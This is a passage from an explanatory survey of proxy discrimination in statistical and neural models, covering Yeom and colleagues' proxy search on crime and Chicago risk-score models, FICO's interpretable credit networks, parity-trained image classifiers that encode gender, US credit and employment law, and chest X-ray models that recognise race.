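Yeom and colleagues are concerned about a different kind of cancellation. A policing model could give members of one race inflated risk scores, and someone could then lower a few of those scores until the racial averages match. Everyone else in the group would still have an inflated score. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that equal overall results are not a complete defense for a practice that disadvantages one group. But Tschantz notes that the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law has a policy of bringing such cases only when the overall results differ too.

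The argument about inflated scores doesn't apply to X₁ − X₂, where Z cancels for every individual. The objection seems right about that model, and saying that the model discriminates by Z would be misleading. The component is still worth knowing about because the cancellation requires both inputs. If X₂ is missing for some people and the software fills in the average, their predictions become X₁ plus a constant, which has an association of 0.5 with Z.

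The crime model contains a much larger cancellation. One of its components had an association of 0.40 with race and an influence of 14.5, so its standard deviation was almost four times that of the final predictions. The rest of the model must cancel most of this variation, which requires a correlation with the component between about −0.96 and −1.

Overlapping inputs probably explain this. The dataset has four separate columns for the share of residents who immigrated within the last three, five, eight and ten years, and a regression can give near-copies like these large coefficients with opposite signs. Slightly different data could produce quite different coefficients, so I wouldn't read much into the figure of 14.5. Cancellation is a reason not to object to X₁ − X₂, but that reason doesn't apply to the crime model, because its predictions still have an association of 0.65 with race.

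### The Chicago list and the exemption for gang membership

Yeom and colleagues found only weak proxies in their second case, a list the Chicago police used until 2019. An algorithm gave people with arrest records a score from 0 to 500 for their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. According to the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, the version in the city's public data used neither race nor sex. The eight inputs were age at the latest arrest, gang affiliation, the trend in recent criminal activity, and five counts of past arrests and victimization.

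The algorithm wasn't public, so Yeom and colleagues trained a regression to reproduce the scores from the same inputs. It explained about 80% of their variance. They then searched it for race proxies, using data on 290,085 Black and white people:

| Minimum association with race | Influence found by exact search | Influence found by approximate search | Approximate search's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
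| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.027 |

They recommend against setting either threshold much above 0.05, because an association of 0.05 already corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. With both thresholds at 0.05, the list passes easily and the crime model fails by a wide margin.

The table also shows weaknesses in both searches. Suppose an auditor sets thresholds of 0.02 for association and 0.20 for influence. The approximate search flags a proxy, but the component it returns has an influence of only 0.19. The auditor might dismiss this as a false positive, even though the exact search finds a real proxy with an influence of 0.23. In the last row, a numerical problem stopped the exact search early, and it returned a slightly weaker component than the approximate search did.

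These results apply only to people already on the list. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the department scored everyone arrested within a four-year period, including people who had not been convicted. If police arrested people of one race more readily, that could affect who was on the list without creating any association between race and scores within it.

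Gang membership was the input most closely associated with race. Yeom and colleagues used it to show how an auditor could exempt an input whose use is justified, arguing that gang membership is a plausible cause of involvement in violence. Under their rule, a proxy is exempt if it meets two conditions:

1. What remains after removing the exempt input is not a proxy.
2. The proxy's association with race is not much higher than that of the exempt input alone.

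The second condition is needed because an input unrelated to race can make a related input a more accurate proxy. Suppose X₁ = Z + N is exempt. An input equal to −N has no association with Z, but adding it to X₁ gives Z exactly. The approximate search can check the first condition by setting the exempt input's α to zero, and the second by raising the association threshold.

With gang membership exempt, every remaining component had an association with race below 0.033, down from a maximum of between 0.06 and 0.07. Yeom and colleagues concluded that much of the proxy use came from this one input.

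The gang label probably did not deserve an exemption. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) ran a similar regression and found that gang affiliation barely affected the scores. The algorithm's designers dropped gang affiliation from the next version. ProPublica's *Chicago Police CLEAR Gang Data* reports many problems with the police records behind the label. In an analysis covered by the Windy City Times, researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago found that 75% of the people labeled as gang members were Black and 21% were Latino. If officers apply a label unevenly, exempting it hides one way race enters the score.

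In the crime model, exempting any single input made little difference, because the other inputs still formed proxies that were nearly as strong. The rule covers only one exempt input at a time, and Yeom and colleagues left extending it to several inputs for future work.

### What fails in a nonlinear model

Shrinking terms produces all the intermediate computations of a linear model, but not all those of a nonlinear model, because a nonlinear model is not a sum with one term per input. In the two-coin example, a search over weighted sums of the inputs would find nothing, even though the network computes Z perfectly.

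Squared correlation is also a poor measure of association for such a model because it captures only straight-line relationships. Sharma created an artificial feature that concentrated a group's members in a narrow range of values. In the most revealing tenth of the data, 91% of people belonged to the group, compared with 20% overall. The feature's correlation with membership was still only 0.02, but a nonlinear model could single out that range.

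The formula for influence also fails for nonlinear models. In a sum, swapping one component's value changes the output by the same amount whatever the other inputs are, so the component's variance is enough to measure its influence. In a nonlinear model, the change can depend on the other inputs, so an auditor has to run the model on many pairs of people to measure influence. The guarantees of the geometric search also fail, because they assume that every possible proxy is a weighted sum of the inputs.

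Part of the method could still work on a neural network whose output is a weighted sum of its last hidden layer's activations, if an auditor treated those activations as the inputs. In the two-coin network, the search would then find h1 − 2·h2. The search wouldn't show which of the original inputs went into each hidden unit, and it could miss a proxy that an earlier layer computed and later layers combined with other information.

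## Credit-scoring networks whose hidden units may read only a few inputs

A developer can train a network whose hidden units are simple enough to understand, instead of searching a finished network for proxies. FICO, the American company behind the FICO credit score, limits the number of inputs each hidden unit can use, usually to two. An analyst can then see which inputs a unit combines and compare its activation across groups.

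Lenders also want readable units because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to tell applicants why they were rejected. Lenders usually give no more than three or four reasons, according to *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable*, a set of FICO slides (Nalborski, 2025).

The evidence that the method works comes from FICO's own patent, slides and blog posts. No independent test seems to have been published.

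### How FICO trains the network

In the patent, Zoldi and Rahman (2021), in *System and method for generating explainable latent features of machine learning models*, begin with an ordinary network in which every hidden unit reads every input. They then add a penalty to the loss:

C = C₀ + (λ/p) Σ|w|

Here C₀ is the prediction error, p is the number of records used in each update, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Σ|w| is the sum of the sizes of the weights. The penalty moves every weight toward zero by the same amount at each update. If that amount is 0.01 and nothing else changes the weights, a weight of 0.1 reaches zero in 10 updates and a weight of 2 in 200. The penalty removes most connections, leaving only those that reduce the prediction error enough to offset it.

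Units that now read one or two inputs need no further work. Zoldi and Rahman usually set the limit at two because people have trouble visualizing more than two dimensions. If a unit still reads more inputs than that, the software trains a small new network to predict the unit's activation from those inputs alone. It applies the same penalty during this training and repeats the process on any new unit that still reads too many inputs.

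### A mortgage example

*Deep But Explainable* (Zoldi and Rahman, 2019) illustrates the method with a mortgage model that has six inputs from a person's credit file and three hidden units. After the penalty was applied, one unit read one input and another read two, but the third still read four: the number of credit accounts, the percentage never delinquent, the number ever 60 or more days overdue, and the number of revolving accounts (such as credit cards) with a balance of at least $500.

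To split this unit, they recorded its activation for each person in the training data. One person had nine accounts, of which 77.8% had never been delinquent and none had ever been 60 days overdue, and three revolving accounts with balances of at least $500. The unit's activation for this person was 0.41, which became the target for the imitation network. After two rounds of splitting, the model had five readable units, which used:

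- the percentage of accounts never delinquent
- the number of debts of at least $500 in collection, and the total mortgage balance
- the percentage of accounts never delinquent, and the number ever 60 or more days overdue
- the percentage of accounts never delinquent, and the number of revolving accounts with a balance of at least $500
- the number of accounts

Nalborski shows how to describe a two-input unit in words. Each input can be low, typical or high, so the unit has nine possible states. For a unit that reads debts in collection and the age of a person's credit, one state is "high number of collections and low credit age". A unit with six inputs would have 729 states, too many to describe one by one.

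### Comparing units across groups

FICO's *Fighting Bias* recommends checking for bias by plotting each unit's activations separately for each group. If the curves for a two-input unit differ, the developer forbids any unit from combining those two inputs, then retrains and rechecks the network until no biased units are left.

FICO tested its networks on the UCI Adult data, the same census data on which a decision tree reconstructed marital status. When race and sex were available, the unrestricted network used them, but the restricted network dropped both and closely resembled a restricted network trained without them. FICO reports "very similar model performance" but gives no accuracy figures. It suggests that the penalty removes weak relationships, including biased ones, and keeps the strongest.

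The network may still have used proxies after dropping race and sex. A penalty of this kind often removes an input when another one carries much the same information, so sex may have dropped out because a proxy made it redundant. The Adult data include relationship status, which often reveals sex, but FICO doesn't say which inputs the restricted network kept.

When FICO skewed the data more heavily toward some groups, the hidden units did differ by race and sex. FICO acknowledges that limiting how many inputs each hidden unit reads doesn't guarantee an unbiased model, so it added a step that forbids pairs of inputs.

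FICO applied for a patent on this step in 2021. A US patent examiner rejected the main claims in February 2026 as obvious in light of earlier inventions, according to Prosecution Insights' *Latent Feature Based Model Bias Mitigation in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The examiner wasn't assessing whether the method removes bias.

### How readable units can add up to a proxy

Every term in the crime-rate regression was easy to read, but 58 of them together formed a proxy for race. The units of a FICO network can also combine into a proxy, even if each is easy to read, because the output layer adds up their contributions.

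A network can compute the majority vote of 25 weak cues with a separate hidden unit for each cue. On the normalized scale that Datta and colleagues used for decision trees, each unit's association with the protected attribute is only about 0.01, but the vote's is about 0.23. Forbidding hidden units from combining particular pairs of inputs would not affect this network, because each unit reads only one cue.

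Forbidding pairs works better against a proxy that depends on an interaction. In the two-coin example, Z is 1 when A and B differ. If no unit can read both coins and the output only adds up the units, the network can't compute Z.

However, FICO's *Deep Dive* explains that splitting complex units produces a network with several layers. In the mortgage example, the new units feed into a later unit that approximates the original and still depends indirectly on all four inputs. If the approximation is accurate, the network computes almost the same thing as before, though its parts are easier to interpret.

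A later unit can also recreate a forbidden combination of inputs. Suppose one unit outputs A and another outputs B. Each unit's activations have the same distribution whether Z is 0 or 1, so both units pass the group comparison. A later unit can then compute max(0, A + B − 1), the step that made the original proxy possible. To avoid this, the developer would have to prevent A and B from being combined anywhere in the network, even indirectly.

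In their patent, Zoldi and Rahman say their method simplifies units "without perceptible loss in predictive power", but they acknowledge that a simpler network may miss subtle distinctions. They suggest dividing people into segments, based on the activations of the original, unrestricted network, and training a separate network for each segment. A combination of inputs that nobody can interpret may therefore determine which network scores an applicant, and that combination could also be a proxy.

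Nalborski adds a training constraint to the output layer that favors a few dominant units, which then supply the reasons given to the applicant. This should make it harder for many small contributions to add up, but small contributions can still matter. In an example from the slides, six units contribute 1.2, 2.3, 0.2, −0.9, −3.2 and 0.1 to a score. The three largest in absolute size add up to 0.3, while all six add up to −0.3, so an explanation based on the top three would leave out the contributions that changed the sign of the total.

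### Limits on the whole model, and what they cost

Statisticians have a stricter way to limit interactions. A generalized additive model adds up a separate curve for each input, and a version called GA2M also includes terms for pairs:

score = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

No later layer combines these terms, so the model can't contain an interaction among three inputs. Suppose an attribute is 1 when an odd number of three fair coins land heads. Knowing any two of the coins doesn't help predict the attribute, so a GA2M trained in the usual way to predict it would give the same prediction for every combination of coins. But a GA2M can still add up many weak cues, so it can contain a proxy like the one in the crime model.

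In *findr*, Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026) add a readable weighted sum of the inputs to a neural network that has no limit on interactions between inputs. During training, they remove from the network's internal features anything that a weighted sum of the inputs could explain, so that it is attributed to the readable part. They then measure how much of the variation in scores comes from each part.

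They compared this model with logistic regression, which uses only a weighted sum, and with an ordinary neural network on eight public credit datasets. Four of them show the range of results:

| Dataset | Logistic regression (AUC) | Neural network (AUC) | findr (AUC) | Share of findr's score variation from the readable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.669 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 40% |
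| Taiwan | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.774 | 53% |
| UK Credit | 0.712 | 0.729 | 0.722 | 75% |
| South German | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.823 | 96% |

On the other four datasets, logistic regression came within 0.014 of the neural network or beat it. Using a fully readable model therefore reduced accuracy a lot on one dataset, moderately on another, and little or not at all on the rest.

These figures don't show how much a limit of two inputs per unit would reduce performance. Some of the large gap on Give Me Some Credit may come from curved effects of single inputs, which a GA2M or a FICO unit could represent.

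FICO's figures don't settle the question either. Zoldi and Rahman report that a neural network for home equity loans improved on a traditional scorecard by about 15% on the KS statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of borrowers who default and those who don't. But the slides show this figure beside the full network, before simplification. For the FICO Score itself, Zoldi and Rahman report that neural networks improved KS by less than 2%.

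The readable part of findr can also mislead when the neural part matters. In the Taiwan data, Medina-Olivares and colleagues changed each input in the direction that should raise risk according to its coefficient. For the worst-affected input, the change lowered the full model's risk estimate for 47% of people.

The penalty for group differences applies to the final score instead of to individual units. The protected attribute is age, split into people aged 25 or under and people over 25. The penalty measures the distance between the two groups' score distributions, separately for borrowers who defaulted and those who didn't. It can therefore reduce the effect of a proxy spread over many inputs without anyone having to find the proxy.

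On the Taiwan data, a light penalty left findr's AUC at 0.774, but a penalty ten times as strong reduced it to 0.665. On a set of vehicle loans, AUC fell from 0.641 to 0.611 under the light penalty and to 0.513 under the strong one, which is close to guessing. Even when the penalty makes scores similar across groups, an auditor can't conclude that the proxy is gone, as the example of the baby ads shows.

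### When a group difference is legitimate

A difference between men and women in a unit's activation doesn't by itself show that the unit is a problem. In the Adult data, 31% of men and 11% of women earned more than $50,000. A network that predicts income accurately will give men higher scores on average, so the activations of some units will almost certainly differ by sex. If FICO's process continued until no unit's activation differed at all, the network would probably lose much of its accuracy.

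Zoldi and Rahman (2019), in *Ethical AI*, report that 4% of Black people are wealthy and live in safe neighborhoods, compared with 30% of white people. The activation of a unit that detected this combination would therefore differ by race. Income clearly affects whether someone can repay a loan, but the case for using neighborhood safety is weaker. The activation curves alone can't show how much income and neighborhood safety each contribute to the unit's value.

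An analyst could check whether the unit still predicts default among people of the same race. Prince and Schwarcz proposed a similar test, which Hellman criticized because zip codes pass it when they also track income.

### What US credit law requires

The regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had referred to an "effects test" since 1977. Under this test, a neutral lending policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group without adequate justification, even if the lender didn't intend the harm. Liability of this kind is called disparate-impact liability.

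The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ended that policy with a rule published in April 2026. The rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), says that the Act does not provide for the effects test. Neutral criteria are now unlawful under the regulation only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of protected characteristics. Lenders still can't use race or sex as a variable in a credit score. They can use age if the score doesn't count old age against an applicant.

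Under this interpretation, a proxy that a network forms during training doesn't violate the Act if nobody intended it. If a lender discovers the proxy and keeps it because it predicts default, that is apparently allowed too, although a court might treat the decision as evidence of intent.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* gives the rule's effective date as July 21, 2026, and notes that courts may disagree with the CFPB's interpretation. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, and two others have assumed so without deciding.

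The Fair Housing Act covers home loans and still allows disparate-impact claims, so a mortgage model like the one in FICO's example could face a challenge. Some state laws also allow such claims. A lender may have to justify or remove a proxy in a mortgage model even if the CFPB's rule would let it keep the same proxy in a credit card model.

The CFPB's reasoning could also make lenders hesitant to use FICO's remedy. The CFPB objected to disparate-impact liability partly because lenders might consider protected characteristics when designing their policies to avoid being sued. A developer who forbids two inputs from interacting because a unit's activation differs by race is arguably considering race in this way, even though the resulting model never receives anyone's race.

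## Image classifiers that learned race and gender because they were trained for equal outcomes

Developers sometimes respond to a biased model by training it to give different groups equal outcomes. This can create a new proxy, because a model that can tell the groups apart can equalize their outcomes while losing less accuracy. The proxies in the earlier cases formed because they helped to predict the label, but fairness training can create one even from an input that is useless for prediction.

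*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) demonstrated this with artificial hiring data on 2,000 people. Employers in the data had hired on work experience alone. Men averaged about 11 years of experience and women about 5, so men got most of the jobs. The data also recorded hair length, which had played no part in hiring but averaged about 18 cm for women and 8 cm for men.

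An ordinary classifier matched past hiring decisions 96% of the time and hired women at 26% of the rate for men. Lipton and colleagues then trained a classifier toward equal hiring rates, giving it experience and hair length but not sex. It hired women at 105% of the rate for men and matched the past decisions only 74% of the time. Some drop in agreement was unavoidable because the past decisions were unequal. But the classifier had closed the gap by favoring long hair. Several women with at least 12 years of experience lost offers because their hair was short, and some less experienced men with long hair gained them.

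To see why training favors this, suppose a model estimates each applicant's chance of being hired and normally accepts anyone above 50%. Accepting a woman with a 48% chance reduces the number of correct predictions by 0.04 on average, while accepting one with a 10% chance reduces it by 0.8. Changing the decisions nearest the cutoff therefore closes the gap and loses the least accuracy, which amounts to a lower cutoff for women and a higher one for men. Lipton and colleagues proved that separate cutoffs give the best possible accuracy for any required degree of equality.

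A model that isn't given people's sex can only imitate separate cutoffs for men and women by inferring sex from its other inputs. If those inputs determine sex exactly, a flexible enough model can match the separate cutoffs exactly. If they only roughly indicate sex, the model helps people whose inputs resemble women's and hurts people whose inputs resemble men's. Lipton and colleagues saw this in real applications to a master's program, after changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections to simulate bias. The inputs predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. Training for equality turned 43 acceptances into rejections, including five for women.

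### Face photographs and a penalty for unequal outcomes

A developer could delete a hair-length column from a table, but can't remove hair length from a photograph that way. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) investigated whether deep networks also recover the protected attribute when they learn from images. Their main dataset, CelebA, contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities with yes/no labels such as "smiling", "attractive" and "male". The researchers picked nine labels and tested all 72 ordered pairs, with the first label as the one to predict and the second as the protected attribute.

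The goal was demographic parity, which means that both groups get positive predictions at the same rate. Lohaus and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, with an extra term in the loss:

penalty = λ × (average output for group 1 − average output for group 0)²

They used twelve values of λ, from 0 to 30. The penalty depends only on the outputs, so a network can lower it either by discarding information about gender or by using that information to shift one group's scores.

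### Reading gender off the last layer

They distinguished these possibilities with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute from a network's activations. After training each network, they froze its weights, ran photographs through it and recorded the activations of the last layer before the output, which in ResNet50 are 2,048 numbers per photograph. They then trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability, to predict the protected attribute.

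The last layer is a good place to look because the network's output, like the probe's, is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. The output could therefore use any direction the probe finds there.

In 71 of the 72 pairs, the probe tended to become more accurate as λ rose, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. For networks that predicted attractiveness, the probe's accuracy on gender rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%. Lohaus and colleagues found the same pattern in FairFace, a set of 108,501 photographs with labels for race, gender and age. Some of the increases were much larger than others:

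| Dataset | Network predicts | Protected attribute | Largest increase in probe accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smiling | Gender | 18.1 |
| CelebA | Attractive | Gender | 9.0 |
| CelebA | Young | Gender | 2.9 |
| FairFace | Under 30 | Gender | 9.7 |
| FairFace | Under 30 | Race (white or not) | 4.5 |

Each figure is the biggest gain that any value of λ produced, so chance probably inflates them slightly.

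Lohaus and colleagues also tried "massaging", which changes some labels before training to equalize the groups. On a smaller network, this usually strengthened the encoding too, but the trend was reversed in 4 of 24 pairs, strongly in one.

### What a probe needs to be compared with

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 60% of the photographs show women, a probe that always predicts "woman" is right 60% of the time. Researchers also have to test the probe on examples it wasn't trained on, because a probe with 2,048 inputs can fit a lot of noise.

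Even then, the probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading information the network had already computed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control for this that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. The difference is called selectivity. In Hewitt and Liang's version, each word keeps the same random label wherever it occurs, so a probe that can memorize words will do well on the control.

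*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes probes on six language models that appeared to recover the colors of objects. The correct color was among the probes' top ten predictions at least 82% of the time. Control probes trained on random labels did as well or better, so the paper rejected all six results.

Lohaus and colleagues could instead compare against the same network trained with λ = 0. The architecture, photographs and type of probe were the same, so the probe's own abilities can't easily explain why its accuracy kept rising with λ. The photographs already contained all the information about gender, and the penalty made that information easier to extract with a weighted sum.

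The probe still shows only that a network encodes gender. It recovered gender roughly 90% of the time from the network trained without a penalty to predict attractiveness, but this doesn't establish whether that network used gender in its predictions. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes earlier research showing that probes can succeed on properties a model doesn't need for its task.

### A network with two heads

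To test for use, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that uses gender openly and compared its decisions with those of the parity-trained networks. They gave ResNet50 two outputs, called heads, that read the same last layer. One head, f, predicts the target, such as attractiveness. The other, g, predicts gender and usually gives a number close to 0 or 1. They then combined the heads:

F = f + a₁g + a₂

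The prediction is "yes" when F is above zero. Suppose g is 1 for men and 0 for women, a₁ is −1 and a₂ is 0.5. A woman then needs an f above −0.5 and a man needs one above 0.5, so the formula applies a different cutoff to each inferred gender.

Both heads are weighted sums of the same activations, so their combination is too, and the two can be merged into one head. The merged network has the same layout as an ordinary ResNet50, so an auditor would find 2,048 output weights and no separate part that computes gender.

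This worked better than the penalty. On eight CelebA tasks with gender as the protected attribute, the merged network could cut the gap between men and women by 80% on all of them, while the penalty could do so on only one.

Lohaus and colleagues then chose a₁ and a₂ to imitate a parity-trained network as closely as possible. On the attractiveness task, the imitation agreed with the original about as often as a second parity-trained network did when it started from different random weights. They could also recover the decisions of a network trained without the penalty by subtracting a multiple of g from the parity-trained network's score. The match was somewhat worse for some other networks and tasks.

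They used the imitation to estimate how much gender affected decisions, replacing each person's g with the median value for the other gender and leaving f unchanged. For the network closest to parity, about 30% of the attractiveness decisions changed, compared with about 7% when they retrained a network from different random weights. For smiling, the penalty had narrowed the gap only from 15 points to 10, and too few decisions changed to support a conclusion.

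The head g would count as a proxy under Datta and colleagues' definition for decision trees. A guess at gender that is right 98% of the time has an association of about 0.75 if the groups are equal in size. Their influence measure replaces that guess with the guess for a random person, who would have the other gender half the time, so the influence would be about 0.15. Both figures exceed the thresholds of 0.1 in the income experiment. The parity-trained network also resembles the retailer that hid its pregnancy predictions by balancing its baby ads, because in both cases an internal step that depends on the attribute makes the outputs less associated with it.

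This is good but indirect evidence that the parity-trained network uses gender, because the swap changed g in the imitation rather than in the network itself. The parity-trained network might have reached similar decisions through features that only correlate with gender, such as makeup or hair length. A more direct test would change the gender direction inside that network and measure the effect on its output.

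### Is this disparate treatment?

In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, prohibits setting different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group.

Lohaus and colleagues argue that a model can commit disparate treatment even if it doesn't receive the attribute when it makes predictions, which several earlier computer science papers had denied. The two-headed network has a different cutoff for each inferred gender by design, and they argue that inferring gender from a photograph is no better than reading it from a form. Courts also accept indirect evidence of disparate treatment, such as a pattern in which "similarly situated" employees of another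 group systematically fared better. If a parity-trained network makes nearly the same decisions as the two-headed one, it produces the same pattern. In the example above, this affects people whose f is between −0.5 and 0.5, because their outcome depends on their inferred gender.

The best reply is that two people with the same f may not be similarly situated, since they are alike only according to a model trained on the original labels. If those labels are biased against women, a woman may be better qualified than a man with the same f, and a lower cutoff for women corrects the error. Lohaus and colleagues accept this defense when the labels are known to be biased and don't directly measure performance. They also point out that anyone can subtract a multiple of g from any model's score and call the remainder f, so the split proves nothing unless f is a meaningful standard by itself. CelebA's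 "attractive" label, which records somebody's opinion, seems like a poor standard.

Kroll and colleagues argued in 2017 that building fairness into a model's design is legally safer than adjusting people's scores by group afterward. Lohaus and colleagues respond that this distinction relied on not knowing how the resulting models behave.

Intent is also harder to deny here than for an accidental proxy, such as the income tree's reconstruction of marital status. A developer adds a parity penalty because of its effect on particular groups, which comes close to the test for intent in *Feeney*. A lender's parity penalty might also count as an intentional proxy under the CFPB's 2026 rule.

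### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments suggest that the effect is real but depends on the method and the data. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognize smiling on a set of CelebA photographs where one gender outnumbered the other nine to one. Their fairness method blended examples from the two groups. Recovery of gender from the last layer fell only slightly, from 83.4% to 82.9%.

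The source of the unfairness may explain the difference. Tian and colleagues created it by making one gender scarce in the training data, and the network's accuracy at detecting smiles rose from 87.6% to 90.5% after fairness training. When fairness doesn't reduce accuracy, separate cutoffs for each gender offer little advantage, so a stronger encoding of gender would help little during training.

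Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, probed networks trained with several fairness methods. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe, averaged across groups so that a larger group doesn't count for more:

| Training method | Adult census data | UTKFace photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% |
| Ordinary training | 71.7% | 69.4% |
| Training against a second network that guesses the attribute | 80.0% | 70.0% |
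| Penalty on dependence between predictions and the attribute | 72.0% | 64.8% |
| FairSplit | 60.5% | 48.9% |

Of these, the penalty on predictions is the most similar to the one Lohaus and colleagues used. It made almost no difference on the census data and reduced recovery on the photographs, so a penalty on outputs doesn't always strengthen the encoding.

Shkabrii and colleagues propose FairSplit, a method that divides the last layer into two parts. It pushes information about the protected attribute into one and makes predictions from the other. When they applied it to features from a large pretrained image model, a linear probe recovered gender from the prediction part only 50–64% of the time, but a small neural network recovered it from the same activations 89–97% of the time. A linear probe's failure to recover an attribute is therefore weak evidence that the attribute is gone.

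Developers can also train a model not to encode the attribute. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), this lowered the AUC for recovering the attribute to 0.542, close to guessing. But Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, found that removing the attribute can make other kinds of unfairness worse. They widened the income gap between groups in the Adult data, then made a model's activations nearly the same for each group. The difference in positive rates between groups fell from 0.40 to 0.04, but the model's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.79 and the difference in error rates rose from 0.28 to 0.40.

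Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the groups differ in the outcome. Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their true rates. In the original Adult data, the true rates for men and women differ by 20 percentage points, so the error rates must add up to at least 20%. Removing the attribute also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Parikh and colleagues point out that if a disease looks different in two groups, a network can make the two groups' activations match only by treating similar patients from different groups differently.

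## Chest X-ray models that can tell a patient's race

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists widely believed nobody could do. The researchers trained standard image networks on three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 200,000 images, to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even when the test images came from a different hospital system. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans (AUC 0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

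A single pixel presumably carries almost no information about race, so the networks must have combined many pixels into a composite proxy. They did this because they were trained on race labels. A network that learns to diagnose disease is not given race labels, and it is harder to find out whether it also forms and uses a race feature.

### The search for an explanation

Gichoya and colleagues checked whether other facts about the patients could explain the result:

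| Information available to the model | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index (BMI) | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| The chest X-ray itself | above 0.95 |

The networks also predicted race well when they couldn't rely on differences in BMI or disease. The AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99 among patients with similar BMIs, and between 0.91 and 0.95 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease. Clipping the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density made little difference.

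In their abstract, Gichoya and colleagues conclude that the networks weren't relying on proxies for race. This seems too strong. *Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of the study, reports that BMI and race were not independent, so BMI is a weak cue to race. BMI is a single number, while an X-ray shows the shape of the whole upper body, and a network could add BMI to dozens of other weak cues that nobody had recorded. The published article does acknowledge that a combination of features could be part of the explanation.

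The team then degraded the images to see which information the networks used. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. Networks could predict race from either kind of image, although severe low-pass filtering reduced their accuracy. Some of the high-pass images were so degraded that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 × 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 × 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

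Hiding parts of the images didn't isolate the source either. When the researchers covered the regions a network seemed to rely on most, the AUC fell but was still at least 0.67. When they divided the images into nine rectangles, removing any one made little difference, and in most cases a network given only one rectangle did almost as well as one given the whole image.

This shows that no single region is necessary, but a feature can be spread over an image in different ways. Many weak cues in different places might add up, like the 101 cues in the earlier majority vote. Or the same cue might be present everywhere, for example if the X-ray machine's settings changed the contrast of the whole image. The networks' success with single rectangles suggests that much of the information is repeated across the image, because 11 of the 101 cues, about a ninth, would be right only 75% of the time,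 compared with 98% for the full set. However, a ninth of a 320 × 320 image still has more than 11,000 pixels, so a network could combine many weak cues within it.

Later research partly explained how models recognize race. Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) linked race recognition to the way staff take an X-ray, and found that correcting for this reduced underdiagnosis bias. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe the patient's position relative to the machine as a major contributor. They also cite research that predicted race from the number of pixels at each brightness level, which contains no information about shapes in the image.

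*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) looked for visible changes in chest X-rays that went with changes in a classifier's estimate of race. More conspicuous bones went with a higher estimated probability that the patient was Black. A larger upper lung volume and collarbones that sat higher relative to the top of the lungs went with a lower probability. The paper's expert panel suspected that collarbone position reflected whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front, but in that case the result should have been the opposite. The panel also warned against treating any of these differences as biological.

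### What a probe shows about a disease model

The concern for patients is that diagnostic networks may use race, not that a network can be trained to predict it. Gichoya and colleagues thought diagnostic networks did use race, and wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes". Their study didn't measure any new disparities but relied on earlier work, such as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), which examined how often models wrongly classified patients from different groups as healthy.

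They had also recovered race from a disease model's last layer with a probe. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, investigated how much this kind of result means. They applied the same probe to four networks, using X-rays from CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford:

| What the network had learned before the probe | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black | AUC, White |
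|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
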